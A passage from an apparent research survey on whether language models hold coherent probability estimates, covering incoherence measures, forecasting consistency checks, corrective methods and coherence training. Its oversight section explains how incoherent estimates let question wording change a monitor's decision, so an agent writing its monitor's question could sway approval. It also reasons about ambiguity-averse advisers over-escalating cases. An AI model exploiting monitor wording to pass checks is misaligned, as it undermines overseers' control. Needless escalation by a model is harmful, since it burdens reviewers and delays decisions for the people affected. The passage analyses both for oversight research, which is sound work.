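Babic objects that comparisons between incoherent agents depend too much on luck, because updating can make an agent less coherent. For example, suppose an agent gives E a probability of 0.20, "A and E" 0.10 and "E without A" 0.12. The two parts add up to 0.02 more than the whole. If the agent learns that E is true and divides by 0.20, as a coherent agent would, it ends up with 0.50 for A and 0.60 for its negation, which add up to 0.10 more than 1. If it instead learns that E is false, and its other credences are coherent, the incoherence disappears. So a low incoherence score may not stay low when the agent gets new evidence. This is a problem for ranking agents by such scores, but not a reason to deny that they have credences.

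Graded measures answer the argument from incoherence, but they don't show that models have credences. The same mathematics applies to any numbers between 0 and 1, including the output of a random number generator. Dies and colleagues used probes of model activations and found almost no exact coherence, though most departures from it were small. They use coherence as a standard of comparison and don't claim that a model has one uniquely defined set of credences.

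### How much incoherence is too much

No accepted threshold separates slightly incoherent credences from numbers that no probability measure usefully summarises. For a claim and its negation, though, there is a natural place to draw a line. Let a be the model's answer for the claim and b its answer for the negation. The nearest coherent probability for the claim is

(a + 1 − b)/2.

If a model gives probability a to a claim and b to its negation, adjusting both equally so that they sum to one moves each by |a + b − 1|/2. The adjusted probabilities then differ from one half by |a − b|/2. If the adjustment is larger than this difference, they reflect the adjustment more than the model's opinion.

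Answers of 0.8 and 0.3 give a probability of 0.75, with a correction of 0.05 and a lean of 0.25. Answers of 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.55, with a correction of 0.25 and a lean of 0.05, so the summary makes the claim more likely than not although the model assigned it only 0.3. The correction exceeds the lean exactly when both answers are on the same side of one half. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, this happened in 42% of pairs for Qwen's first-token readout, 12% for its written answers and 7% for Jev. By this standard, a single measure is a reasonable summary of most of Jev's answers and most of Qwen's written answers, but a poor summary of Qwen's token probabilities.

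The pattern of the errors matters as well as their size, because a consistent distortion is easy to undo. If a readout always returns 70% of a coherent probability, it turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.49 and 0.21, and dividing by 0.7 restores the originals. An interpretationist could say that such a model has coherent credences and a bad readout. Errors that differ from claim to claim can't be corrected this way, and they seem to be common. In most of the models that Potash tested, a general tendency to answer too high or too low explained at most a sixth of the persistent incoherence.

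Because the measured probability depends on the readout, the phrase "the model's credence" is ambiguous. One readout might be right and the others wrong, or all of them might be imperfect measurements of one state. Smolin and Wilder's results support the second option for the strongest models. Qwen is a harder case, because its token probabilities for negated statements are too low and its written probabilities for them are too high. One underlying state could still explain both errors if they are stable, but someone would have to show that it predicts both readouts on new questions.

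The credence may instead belong to an instance, meaning a model together with the text in its context window. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's outputs after one piece of reasoning helped predict its outputs after a different piece of reasoning about the same case, but usually less well than outputs after the same reasoning did. Instances of one model thus seem to share many beliefs and to change them as they reason. If credences belong to instances, two instances could disagree, as two people do, without either being incoherent.

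But this can't be the whole explanation. An average of coherent sets of probabilities is coherent, so if every instance had coherent credences, and the question didn't affect which credences an instance formed, averaging over many runs would remove the incoherence. In GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts, averaging removed only a modest part of it. The question itself must have affected the answers, which is much harder to reconcile with stable beliefs than random variation would be.

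### Beliefs that one number cannot express

An agent that avoids unknown odds may still have orderly beliefs. A set of probability measures, called a credal set, can represent a state of belief. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Isaac Levi's work helped establish this idea, and Peter Walley's framework is one of the standard foundations for reasoning with imprecise probabilities. A credal set gives each event a lower and an upper probability. The range between them is for cases where, as *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) puts it, the "evidence does not justify a precise value".

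An agent whose belief is a range of probabilities has to misreport it when asked for one number. Suppose its range for a claim is 0.3 to 0.7. If it reports the midpoint, 0.5, it gives the same answer as for a fair coin, though it knows far more about the coin. If it is a maxmin agent and reports the most it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, it will answer 0.3. It will also answer 0.3 for the negation, so the two answers sum to 0.6 and fail a test of additivity even though its beliefs don't contradict each other.

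Ranges have their own standard of consistency. According to *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), lower and upper probabilities avoid a sure loss if at least one ordinary probability measure lies between them. Ranges of 0.3 to 0.8 for a claim and 0.2 to 0.6 for its negation meet this condition, since probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 fit. Ranges of 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.7 fail, because their lowest values already sum to 1.1. Dragonevskiy uses this condition to distinguish honest ignorance from incoherence. A wide range is ignorance if some coherent probabilities fit inside all the ranges. If none do, the ranges are incoherent however wide they are.

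Imprecise beliefs don't fit the details of Qwen's token probabilities, although they could explain why those probabilities sum to too little. If Y and Z exclude each other, the lower probability of "Y or Z" must be at least the sum of their lower probabilities. Qwen's probabilities averaged 0.238 for single labels, so they should have averaged at least 0.476 for the either-or statements, but they averaged 0.435. Qwen's probability for the same event also changed when the question was phrased as "not X", whereas an event has only one lower probability. Part of the shortfall on the either-or questions may come from the readout, but the pattern looks more like a bias toward answering "no" than caution about weak evidence. Jev's answers for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, but lower probabilities for mutually exclusive labels can't sum to more than 1.

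The language models' choices between urns don't show that they have sets of probability measures either. The experiments did not rule out indifference between the urns, and even a strict preference for known odds is compatible with a single precise distribution. In the smooth model of ambiguity aversion, an agent has one such distribution over the urn's possible compositions and dislikes the spread in the odds they imply.

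If models did have imprecise beliefs, a range would show users how precise an estimate the evidence supports, which a single number can't. Someone who should act only when a risk exceeds 10% could act on a range of 15% to 30%, do nothing on 2% to 6%, and look for more evidence on 5% to 30%. This depends on how the range is produced. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) says the range should strictly reflect the evidence in the training data, especially where data are scarce or conditions have changed. A range that a chatbot writes on request is just more generated text, with no guarantee that it reflects that evidence. If a model always wrote "0 to 1", its answers would never contradict each other, but they would give users no information.

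### What evidence would favour each view

The views make different predictions, though researchers have tested few of them directly:

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Credences are internal states | One representation tracks truth across subjects and under negation, and altering it shifts written probabilities and bets together | Each subject or type of question has its own representation |
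| Credences are whatever best predicts behaviour | One number per claim predicts answers about the claim's negation and parts, including in new settings | Good predictions need a separate number for each wording |
| Outputs are only text or scores | Stated probabilities follow common phrases in the training text and have little to do with the model's decisions | Stated probabilities respond properly to new evidence and guide unfamiliar decisions |
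| Credences are imprecise | Ranges narrow as evidence accumulates and match the prices at which the model will buy and sell | One probability explains every choice once a bonus breaks the ties |

The test in the second row would modestly extend Smolin and Wilder's experiment. They would need to add questions about each event's complement and parts, and check whether the hidden number inferred from the original questions predicted the answers to the new ones. If it did, their result would hold for sets of related events as well as single events.

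It would not persuade everyone. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. A mentalist would also want to know what causes the behaviour, and the experiment in the first row is more informative about that. If altering one internal state changed a model's bets but not its written probabilities, its decisions would depend on something that its stated confidence did not reflect. This possibility worries researchers who want honest models.

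## Whether coherence improves forecasts, and how it can be increased

Coherence matters even to someone who only wants good forecasts, because for any incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. But the guaranteed gain is usually small, and making models more coherent has seldom made them much more accurate.

### Why some coherent forecast always scores better

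A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who knows an event's true probability gets the best expected score by stating it. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In 2009, Joel Predd and colleagues proved that James Joyce's result about incoherent credences holds for a broad class of proper scoring rules.

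Suppose a model gives a bill a 0.7 chance of passing and a 0.5 chance of not passing. The two numbers sum to 1.2, so the nearest coherent pair is 0.1 lower on each, or 0.6 and 0.4. These are the total squared errors:

| | Original: 0.7 and 0.5 | Corrected: 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The bill passes | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| The bill does not pass | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

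The correction lowers the total squared error by 0.02 whichever outcome occurs. Each pair of forecasts can be plotted as a point on a plane. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. The total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. By Pythagoras's theorem, this equals the squared distance from the forecast to the nearest point on the line, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, plus the squared distance from that point to the outcome. Moving the forecast to the nearest point removes the first part and leaves the second unchanged.

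With more events, the coherent forecasts fill a shape whose corners are the possible outcomes. If p is the original set of forecasts, c the nearest coherent set and o the outcome, then

Σ(cᵢ − oᵢ)² ≤ Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)² − Σ(pᵢ − cᵢ)².

Dragonevskiy shows that this also holds if the correction enforces only some of the rules of probability. That is useful because checking all of them can take too long.

The guarantee applies only to the total error, so an individual forecast can get worse. If the bill passes, the squared error of the first forecast rises from 0.09 to 0.16, while that of the second falls from 0.25 to 0.16. In that case, someone who had asked only whether the bill would pass would have done better with the original forecast.

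Removing the contradiction also does not make the forecasts accurate. If the bill's true chance of passing is 0.1, the correction lowers the expected total score only from 0.70 to 0.68, whereas forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would have an expected total of 0.18.

The gain from the correction shrinks quickly as forecasts approach coherence. If the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to a total that differs from 1 by s, the correction lowers their Brier score by s²/4. A difference of 0.293, the average for Qwen's first-token readout, gives a reduction of about 0.021, while a difference of 0.064, the average for Jev, gives only 0.001.

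### Consistency checks for forecasters

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduced an automated test of forecasters that can be run before any outcomes are known. It extended 2023 work by Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr, who found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were inconsistent on simple forecasting questions.

In the test, GPT-4o turns ordinary forecasting questions into groups of logically related questions, and the forecaster answers each one separately. The researchers then check the answers against ten rules. To compare violations of different rules, they treat the forecasts as prices set by a market maker that pays traders according to the logarithmic score. Their arbitrage metric is the largest profit a trader can guarantee by moving the prices, so some coherent set of forecasts is certain to beat the original by that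 amount on the logarithmic score.

For an event with probability p and a negation with probability q, the metric is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For 0.7 and 0.5, V is 0.043 and the trader moves the prices to about 0.604 and 0.396, close to the Brier correction. V gives more weight to violations near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 have a sum that is 0.1 away from 1, as do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, but V is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. Paleka and colleagues count a V of 0.01 or more as a failure. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions.

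The researchers tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 they had generated from news articles. All the questions had known answers, so the researchers could also compute Brier scores. The table gives the correlation between each forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

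| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
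| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | The law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks were the best predictors of accuracy on both sets of questions. The correlation for negation changed sign from one set to the other, which is a reason for caution. With so few forecasters, any single correlation is imprecise.

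Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the researchers compared consistency with general ability as predictors of accuracy. Error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had correlations with the Brier score of 0.55 on the first set and 0.38 on the second. The combined arbitrage metric had only slightly stronger correlations. A second consistency metric had correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. It measures how many standard deviations a group of forecasts lies from what random sampling from a single model of the world would produce. In the later study of stock forecasts, more coherent models were also more accurate. But neither study shows that making a given model more consistent would make it more accurate.

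### Whether models are already consistent

Ten months later, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion. It introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that draws its questions from live prediction markets, and found the logical consistency of most models "already reliable and largely mature".

The comparison covered 21 model versions and two kinds of consistency. If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, such as one team winning a championship, their probabilities should sum to 1 within a small tolerance. Each version passed this test in at least 99.3% of cases. If one outcome implies another, as a bitcoin price above $220,000 implies a price above $200,000, the first should not get a higher probability than the second. Scores on this test ranged from 90.1% for Grok-3-Mini to 99.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

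The prompts probably explain much of the disagreement with Paleka and colleagues. Prophet Arena lists all of an event's outcomes in one request and asks for all the probabilities in one reply. A model can then choose the last number to make the list sum to 1, and can compare its probabilities for different price levels to keep them in the right order. The request also includes the latest market price of every outcome. Traders have a financial incentive to keep those prices roughly consistent, so a model that stayed close to them would pass both tests without any logical reasoning.

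Other experiments support this explanation. GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts became almost perfectly coherent when it gave them all together. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. One item describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends looking for birds. A coherent model can't give a higher probability to Tomasz driving a truck and belonging to a birdwatching club than to him driving a truck. Jhang measured how far the probability of the combined statement exceeded that of its less likely part, counting negative differences too. On average, this excess was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher when the estimates were requested separately than when they were requested together, for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The direction was clear in all four cases, but the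 effect was smaller than the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as the threshold for practical importance.

Prophet Arena's data also suggest some remaining inconsistency. In a side experiment, Yang and colleagues asked five models for the probability of "no" as well as "yes", then averaged the "yes" probability with 1 minus the "no" probability. If the two answers had always summed to 1, the average would have equalled the original forecast, and so the Brier score would have stayed the same. It changed for all five models, though random variation between replies could account for part of this.

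The different prompts may be only part of the explanation. Prophet Arena used mostly newer models, and its two scores cover only two simple rules. It has no equivalent of the conditional checks that best predicted accuracy elsewhere. Asking the same models about the same events one outcome at a time, without market prices, would show how much of their consistency depends on the prompt.

### Correcting forecasts after the model has answered

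The simplest remedy is to adjust the model's answers to a nearby coherent set without changing the model itself. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which does this with GPT-4o-mini. To forecast an event, it also asks the model about a related event, such as the negation. It then calculates the coherent pair of probabilities that the arbitrage trader would choose and returns the one for the original event.

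The system's answers can still be inconsistent, because it forms a new pair for every question. Suppose the base model gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6 and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. The system combines the first two numbers to answer the original question with about 0.55, and the last two to answer the paraphrase with about 0.65, so its answers are still 0.10 apart. The researchers therefore applied the procedure to its own output up to four times. Each round further reduced violations of the rule they had targeted, most for negation and least for the law of total probability. But the system didn't reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other rules.

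This is compatible with the dominance theorem, which concerns the total score for both questions in a pair. ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the two corrected forecasts, which may be worse than the original. A forecaster can also satisfy a few rules without knowing anything. One that always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and total-probability checks, and has a Brier score of 0.25.

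Averaging the "yes" and "no" answers in Prophet Arena is the same kind of correction, since it moves the pair to its nearest coherent point. On 100 events, it lowered the Brier score by 0.002 to 0.008 for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but raised it by 0.007 for Llama 4 Scout. The theorem guarantees only that the corrected forecast beats the average score of the two original answers. If a model's answers about "no" are much worse than its answers about "yes", the average can be worse than the "yes" answers alone. Averaging over four wordings of the ordinary question gave gains of similar size, so much of the benefit may have come from averaging and not from asking about the negation.

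Dragonevskiy applied a full projection to an untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B on simple facts. The projection raised the share of correct answers from 52.7% to 61.2% for statements paired with their negations, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% for statements paired with a version in another question format.

The second result is consistent with the theorem because the share of correct answers is not a proper score. Suppose a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.55 in one format and 0.35 in the other. Software that treats anything above 0.5 as "true" gets one of the two right. Projection changes both to 0.45, so the software gets both wrong, even though the total squared error falls from 0.625 to 0.605. A correction that lowers the total squared error can therefore make a user's yes-or-no decisions less accurate.

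### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve a guess by guessing again and averaging the two. Jhang tested whether something similar works for language models. In the multi-estimate format, a model gives five weighted estimates in a single reply, and software computes their weighted mean. In the example about Tomasz, GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates from 0.5% to 5% with a weighted mean of 1.925%, almost the same as its direct answer of 2%.

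The main study included 45 preregistered tests on five model configurations. Some compared the two formats, and others looked for biases in direct answers. Only 11 confirmed an effect in a particular direction, and only one effect, a harmful one, was clearly larger than its preset threshold for practical importance. It arose when the prompt stated that an outcome had occurred and then asked for its probability, which should be 100%. On these prompts, the multi-estimate format moved GPT-OSS-120B's average answer 10.7 points further below 100%, but moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's 4.2 points closer to 100%.

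The effect on anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, also varied. On a scale where 0 means no pull and 1 means the estimate moves in full proportion to the number, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.95 to 0.34, while GPT-OSS-120B worsened from 0.04 to 0.20. The format had no confirmed effect on how far models overrated combined statements, which is the most relevant finding for coherence.

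A follow-up experiment traced the harm to asking models for weights as well as estimates, which raised the average error by 2.75 points on problems that required Bayes' rule and by 2.05 points on problems that described the same rates as successes or failures. Once a model had given both, the error differed by less than 0.1 points depending on whether software used the weights or ignored them.

Jhang also tried asking models for the probabilities of three exhaustive options together, then rescaling them to sum to 1. This reduced one measure of error, but Jhang couldn't confirm that the probabilities became more accurate. Rescaling always makes the list coherent, so a sum of 1 afterwards isn't evidence that the individual probabilities are good.

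Repeated yes-or-no decisions produce worse forecasts than a written probability. Yang and colleagues asked five models for ten such decisions per question and used the share of "yes" answers as the forecast. The models' Brier scores worsened from 0.165–0.196 to 0.231–0.267. This share may mainly reflect which outcome the model thinks is more likely, rather than how likely it thinks that outcome is.

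### Training models to be coherent

In the August 2026 version of *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes using arbitrage profit as a training penalty. The penalty needs no correct answers and changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. A second model could invent questions that target the first model's weaknesses. Andrews ran no training experiment, and warns that the penalty should only supplement other training signals, because a coherent model's probabilities may still be very inaccurate.

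Dragonevskiy's experiments, published in September 2026, show that this idea can make a model more coherent but also less accurate. The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on simple facts, with or without a penalty equal to the profit from two kinds of bets. One kind exploited contradictions between a statement and its negation, and the other exploited differences between a Russian and an English question format. The penalty reduced the median profit on negations from 0.331 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model's answers to questions that required chaining comparisons became no more accurate than guessing. Some models that collapsed in this way were coherent because they gave every statement a probability near 0.5, while others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

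The second experiment added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known. These are the averages over ten runs of each kind of training:

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit, negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit, two question formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Average profit, chains of comparisons | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
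| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

Coherence improved greatly with no loss of accuracy, and the improvement extended to chains of comparisons, which the betting penalty had not covered. Two of the ten runs still missed the preset standard for stability, one of them narrowly. A later test used the Brier penalty without the betting penalty. It reduced the profit on negations to 0.118 but did not reduce the differences between formats, so the betting penalty was responsible for the earlier reduction in those differences.

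The recipe was less reliable on a larger model. With 7 billion parameters, the profit on negations fell to zero, but accuracy on facts dropped to 51% in one of four runs. Dragonevskiy also replaced the fixed bets with a small network that had to find profitable bets itself, somewhat like Andrews's second model. The network learned to place 75% of its stakes on genuine contradictions, up from about half at the start.

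A model can become more accurate while becoming less coherent. In the column for training on facts alone, the model got far more facts right than before but became easier to exploit on all three measures. Training on forecasts may work differently. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts reduced violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks, although the training did not reward consistency. Dragonevskiy's experiments used facts such as capital cities, so they don't show whether a coherence penalty would improve forecasts of future events.

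### Why recalibration can leave forecasts incoherent

A common way to improve forecasts is to recalibrate them. If events that a model gives a 90% probability happen only 75% of the time, software can replace each 90% forecast with 75%. Recalibration adjusts each forecast separately, so it doesn't check whether related forecasts are consistent with each other.

Like Cora with her forecasts of rain, a model can be calibrated and still incoherent on every question. In an example from Kato, an event happens half the time. A model always assigns the event a probability of 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, but always assigns its complement 0.5. Each probability matches how often the events assigned that probability happen, so recalibration would change nothing. Yet the probabilities of the event and its complement always sum to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1.

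Recalibration can create incoherence. Suppose the past forecasts used for recalibration never include both an event and its negation, and that events forecast at 90% happened 75% of the time while events forecast at 10% happened 20% of the time. Recalibration would then change coherent forecasts of 90% for an event and 10% for its negation to 75% and 20%, which sum to 95% instead of 100%.

Matta and colleagues argue that calibration is not enough to judge a model's confidence, because a trivially incoherent method can be calibrated and the result depends on which questions the test includes. For example, a method that gives 0.3 to everything is calibrated on a set of questions where 30% of the answers are "yes", but it also gives 0.3 to the negation of each question. Their benchmark, CoherenceBench, therefore tests confidence estimates for structural coherence, faithfulness and usefulness.

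The opposite repair has a similar limitation. In Kato's example, moving each pair to the nearest coherent point changes 1 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.25, and changes 0 and 0.5 to 0.25 and 0.75. This halves the total squared error, from 0.25 to 0.125, but it also makes the forecasts of the event itself, which were perfect, miscalibrated. Someone who knew that the first question gets better answers should ignore the second answer and set the complement's probability to 1 minus the first. Adjusting both answers equally is a sensible default only when nobody knows which one to trust.

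### How accurate current models are

The most recent broad comparison of forecasting accuracy finds only a modest advantage over a very simple method. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested four Claude and two Qwen models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models saw only the question and could not search for information. For questions that resolved after June 2025, the Claude models had these Brier scores:

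| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 |
| Always giving the overall share of "yes" outcomes | 0.216 |

The larger Qwen model was about as accurate as the constant forecast, and the smaller one was less accurate. Newer Claude versions were no better than older ones, and accuracy depended more on the subject than on the version. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, though there were only 34 geopolitical questions. Three Claude models have training data that extends past June 2025, so they may have seen some of the outcomes.

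Models do better relative to the crowd when they are given information. In Prophet Arena, which provides news summaries and market prices, GPT-5 with high reasoning scored 0.184 on 1,367 events and the market scored 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. Because GPT-5 was given the market's prices, it needed little skill of its own to match the market. Betting on its forecasts would have returned about 94 cents per dollar, and no other model would have broken even. Several models beat the market on forecasts made long before an event, but the market was more accurate in the final hours.

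We found no comparable scores for the strongest models of late 2026. The stock study covers somewhat newer models than these two comparisons, but it provides little evidence of the models' general forecasting ability because next-day returns are almost unpredictable.

Opus 4.1 beat the constant forecast by 0.033, which gives a scale for judging how much a coherence correction could help. If the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 0.2 more or less than 1, removing that discrepancy would improve the score by 0.01, nearly a third of Opus 4.1's advantage. Removing a discrepancy of 0.05 would improve it by less than 0.001.

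Many of the remaining errors probably have other causes, such as false memories. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each forecast, they took the ten most similar past questions and checked whether the model remembered their outcomes. Each outcome that the model remembered wrongly, rather than partly correctly, was associated with a forecast Brier loss about 0.02 higher. Each one that it didn't remember at all was associated with an increase of only about 0.007. The study is observational, so a third factor, such as thin training data on a subject, could cause both the false memories and the poor forecasts. But a model that misremembers who won the last election can make perfectly consistent forecasts based on that mistake, and no consistency check would reveal it.

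## What incoherence and ambiguity aversion mean for oversight

Automated systems increasingly use a model's probability estimates to trigger actions, such as flagging a claim, sending a case to a person or blocking an AI agent's next step. If those estimates are incoherent, the action can depend on how someone worded the question. The model's attitude to risk and to unknown odds can also affect the decision if the model itself chooses when to act.

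### One threshold and two questions

Suppose software flags any case with at least a 0.3 probability of being unsafe. When asked for the probability that a case is unsafe, the model gives 0.35, so the software flags it. When asked for the probability that the same case is safe, the model gives 0.75, which implies a 0.25 probability that it is unsafe, so the software passes it. The two answers add up to 1.10, which is closer to 1 than Qwen's answers were on average with either readout.

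If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of a and "safe" a probability of b, the two questions lead to different actions when the threshold lies between a and 1 − b. Answers of 0.9 and 0.2 also add up to 1.10, but the software flags the case either way. The damage therefore depends on how large the gaps are near the threshold. For Jev, Li and colleagues found an average gap of 0.142 when its first answer was between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.018 when that answer was within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Its gaps are therefore most likely to change the action when the threshold is near the middle of the range. Qwen's first-token gaps were large at every level of confidence.

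Good calibration doesn't prevent this problem, even if the model is calibrated on both questions. Consider 200 cases in two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 100 |
| Cases that are unsafe | 35 | 15 |
| Answer to "Is it unsafe?" | 0.35 (flag) | 0.15 (pass) |
| Answer to "Is it safe?" | 0.75 (pass) | 0.75 (pass) |

The answers to the first question match the frequencies in each group. The answers to the second match the overall frequency, since 150 of the 200 cases are safe. But the software flags group A when it uses the first set of answers, and lets all 35 of that group's unsafe cases through when it uses the second. An evaluator who tested calibration on only one question would be even less likely to notice this difference.

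A threshold of 0.3 is right if a missed unsafe case carries a loss of 7 units and a false alarm a loss of 3. At that threshold, the first question leads to 65 false alarms and 15 misses, for a total loss of 300. The second leads to 50 misses, for a total loss of 350.

Moving each pair of answers to the nearest coherent point gives group A a probability of exactly 0.30, which does little to settle how to handle those cases. Another option is to ask both questions and send a case to a person whenever the answers lead to different actions, which here means all of group A and none of group B. Li and colleagues advise against mixing probabilities from different question forms in one decision rule, and Jev's developer warns users not to apply a threshold tuned on one form to another. Putting related questions in the same request made GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts almost perfectly coherent, but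 left Jev's average gap at 0.064.

Whoever words the question can influence the result, so an AI agent that needs a monitor's approval should not be able to write the monitor's question.

### Perceived risk and willingness to act

A developer can instead tell the model the threshold and let it decide. Smolin and Wilder did this with thresholds from 5% to 33%, then estimated the probability at which each model acted half the time. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructions, while Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B followed them less closely. A weaker model told to act when the probability is above 20% may therefore use a different threshold.

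Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate how risky a situation seems to a model from what the model does about it. They tested 100 people and six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on three tasks:

- In drone navigation, a hidden wind pushed the drone off course. Correcting for the wind counted as cautious, and pressing ahead counted as aggressive.
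- In clinical triage, participants watched a patient's vital signs change and assigned one of five levels of urgency.
- In investment, they divided money among assets with low, medium and high volatility.

Participants also rated the risk from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted decisions into five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive, and estimated the average decision at each risk rating. Comparing models at equal ratings is meant to hold belief constant. This adjustment is statistical, because the experiment did not give the models a fixed probability of danger.

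Five of the six models kept the same order from cautious to aggressive across the drone, triage and investment tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive in the drone task but the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement among the other five, but leaving out the exception makes the pattern look stronger than it is. An operator who had tested Grok 4 only on the drone task would have wrongly expected it to be aggressive in triage. Grok 4 was also less predictable within triage. At similar risk ratings, it chose its most common category 66% of the time, compared with at least 91% for the others.

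The main weakness is that models may use the rating scale differently. Suppose two models judge a patient identically and assign the same urgency, but one rates the risk at 60 and the other at 40. The first will look more aggressive because it took the same action at a higher stated risk. In the drone task, models rated the risk after the flight, so collisions may have influenced their ratings. The triage task penalized underestimating urgency more than overestimating it, so some caution was correct.

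The models' attitudes covered a narrower range than people's, but six models would usually cover a narrower range than 100 people even if models varied as much as people do. None of the three tasks had a version with known odds, so the results can't separate ambiguity aversion from ordinary risk aversion.

### How an ambiguity-averse adviser might behave

No study appears to have tested how ambiguity aversion affects the advice models give, and the Ellsberg experiments don't settle whether models are ambiguity averse. The likely effects on advice are therefore inferred from the theory.

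Ambiguity aversion would favour familiar options. Suppose a hospital can choose between a treatment with a known success rate of 60% and a newer one whose rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. An adviser that treats every rate in that range as equally likely puts the new treatment at 65% and recommends it. A maxmin adviser compares 60% with the worst case of 50% and recommends the old one. If doctors always follow this advice, they never collect the data that would narrow the range, so the adviser has no reason to change its recommendation.

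An ambiguity-averse adviser would also escalate too often. Suppose the evidence supports any probability from 0.05 to 0.35 that a case is unsafe, and the threshold for flagging it is 0.3. An adviser that uses the midpoint, 0.20, lets the case pass, while one that uses the worst case, 0.35, flags it. With ranges this wide, the worst-case adviser flags every case with a midpoint of at least 0.15. That would be the right threshold if missing an unsafe case were 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm, but the operator chose 0.3 because a miss is only 2.3 times as bad. The operator has already allowed for the greater harm of a miss, and the adviser adds a second margin.

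The extra flags would fall mainly on unusual cases, such as loan applicants with short credit histories, because there is the least evidence about them. Reviewers would also spend time on these flags that they may need for more dangerous cases.

Such caution still makes sense when a mistake is irreversible, when a reviewer can easily find the missing information, or when an opponent may have chosen the unfamiliar case on purpose. It is less helpful when waiting is dangerous. If the risk of leaving a patient untreated is also unknown, for example, worst-case reasoning applies to both treating and waiting, so it does not automatically favour waiting.

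A researcher could test for over-escalation by giving a model pairs of cases with the same stated average risk, estimated from 1,000 similar patients in one case and from ten in the other. If its decision is final, a model that minimizes expected loss should treat both cases alike, while an ambiguity-averse model would escalate the ten-patient case more often.

### Checking answers that people cannot grade

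In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed using consistency checks where people cannot judge whether a model's answers are correct. Few people can tell whether a superhuman chess program has evaluated a position correctly. But if it gives different values to two equivalent positions, anyone can see that at least one value is wrong.

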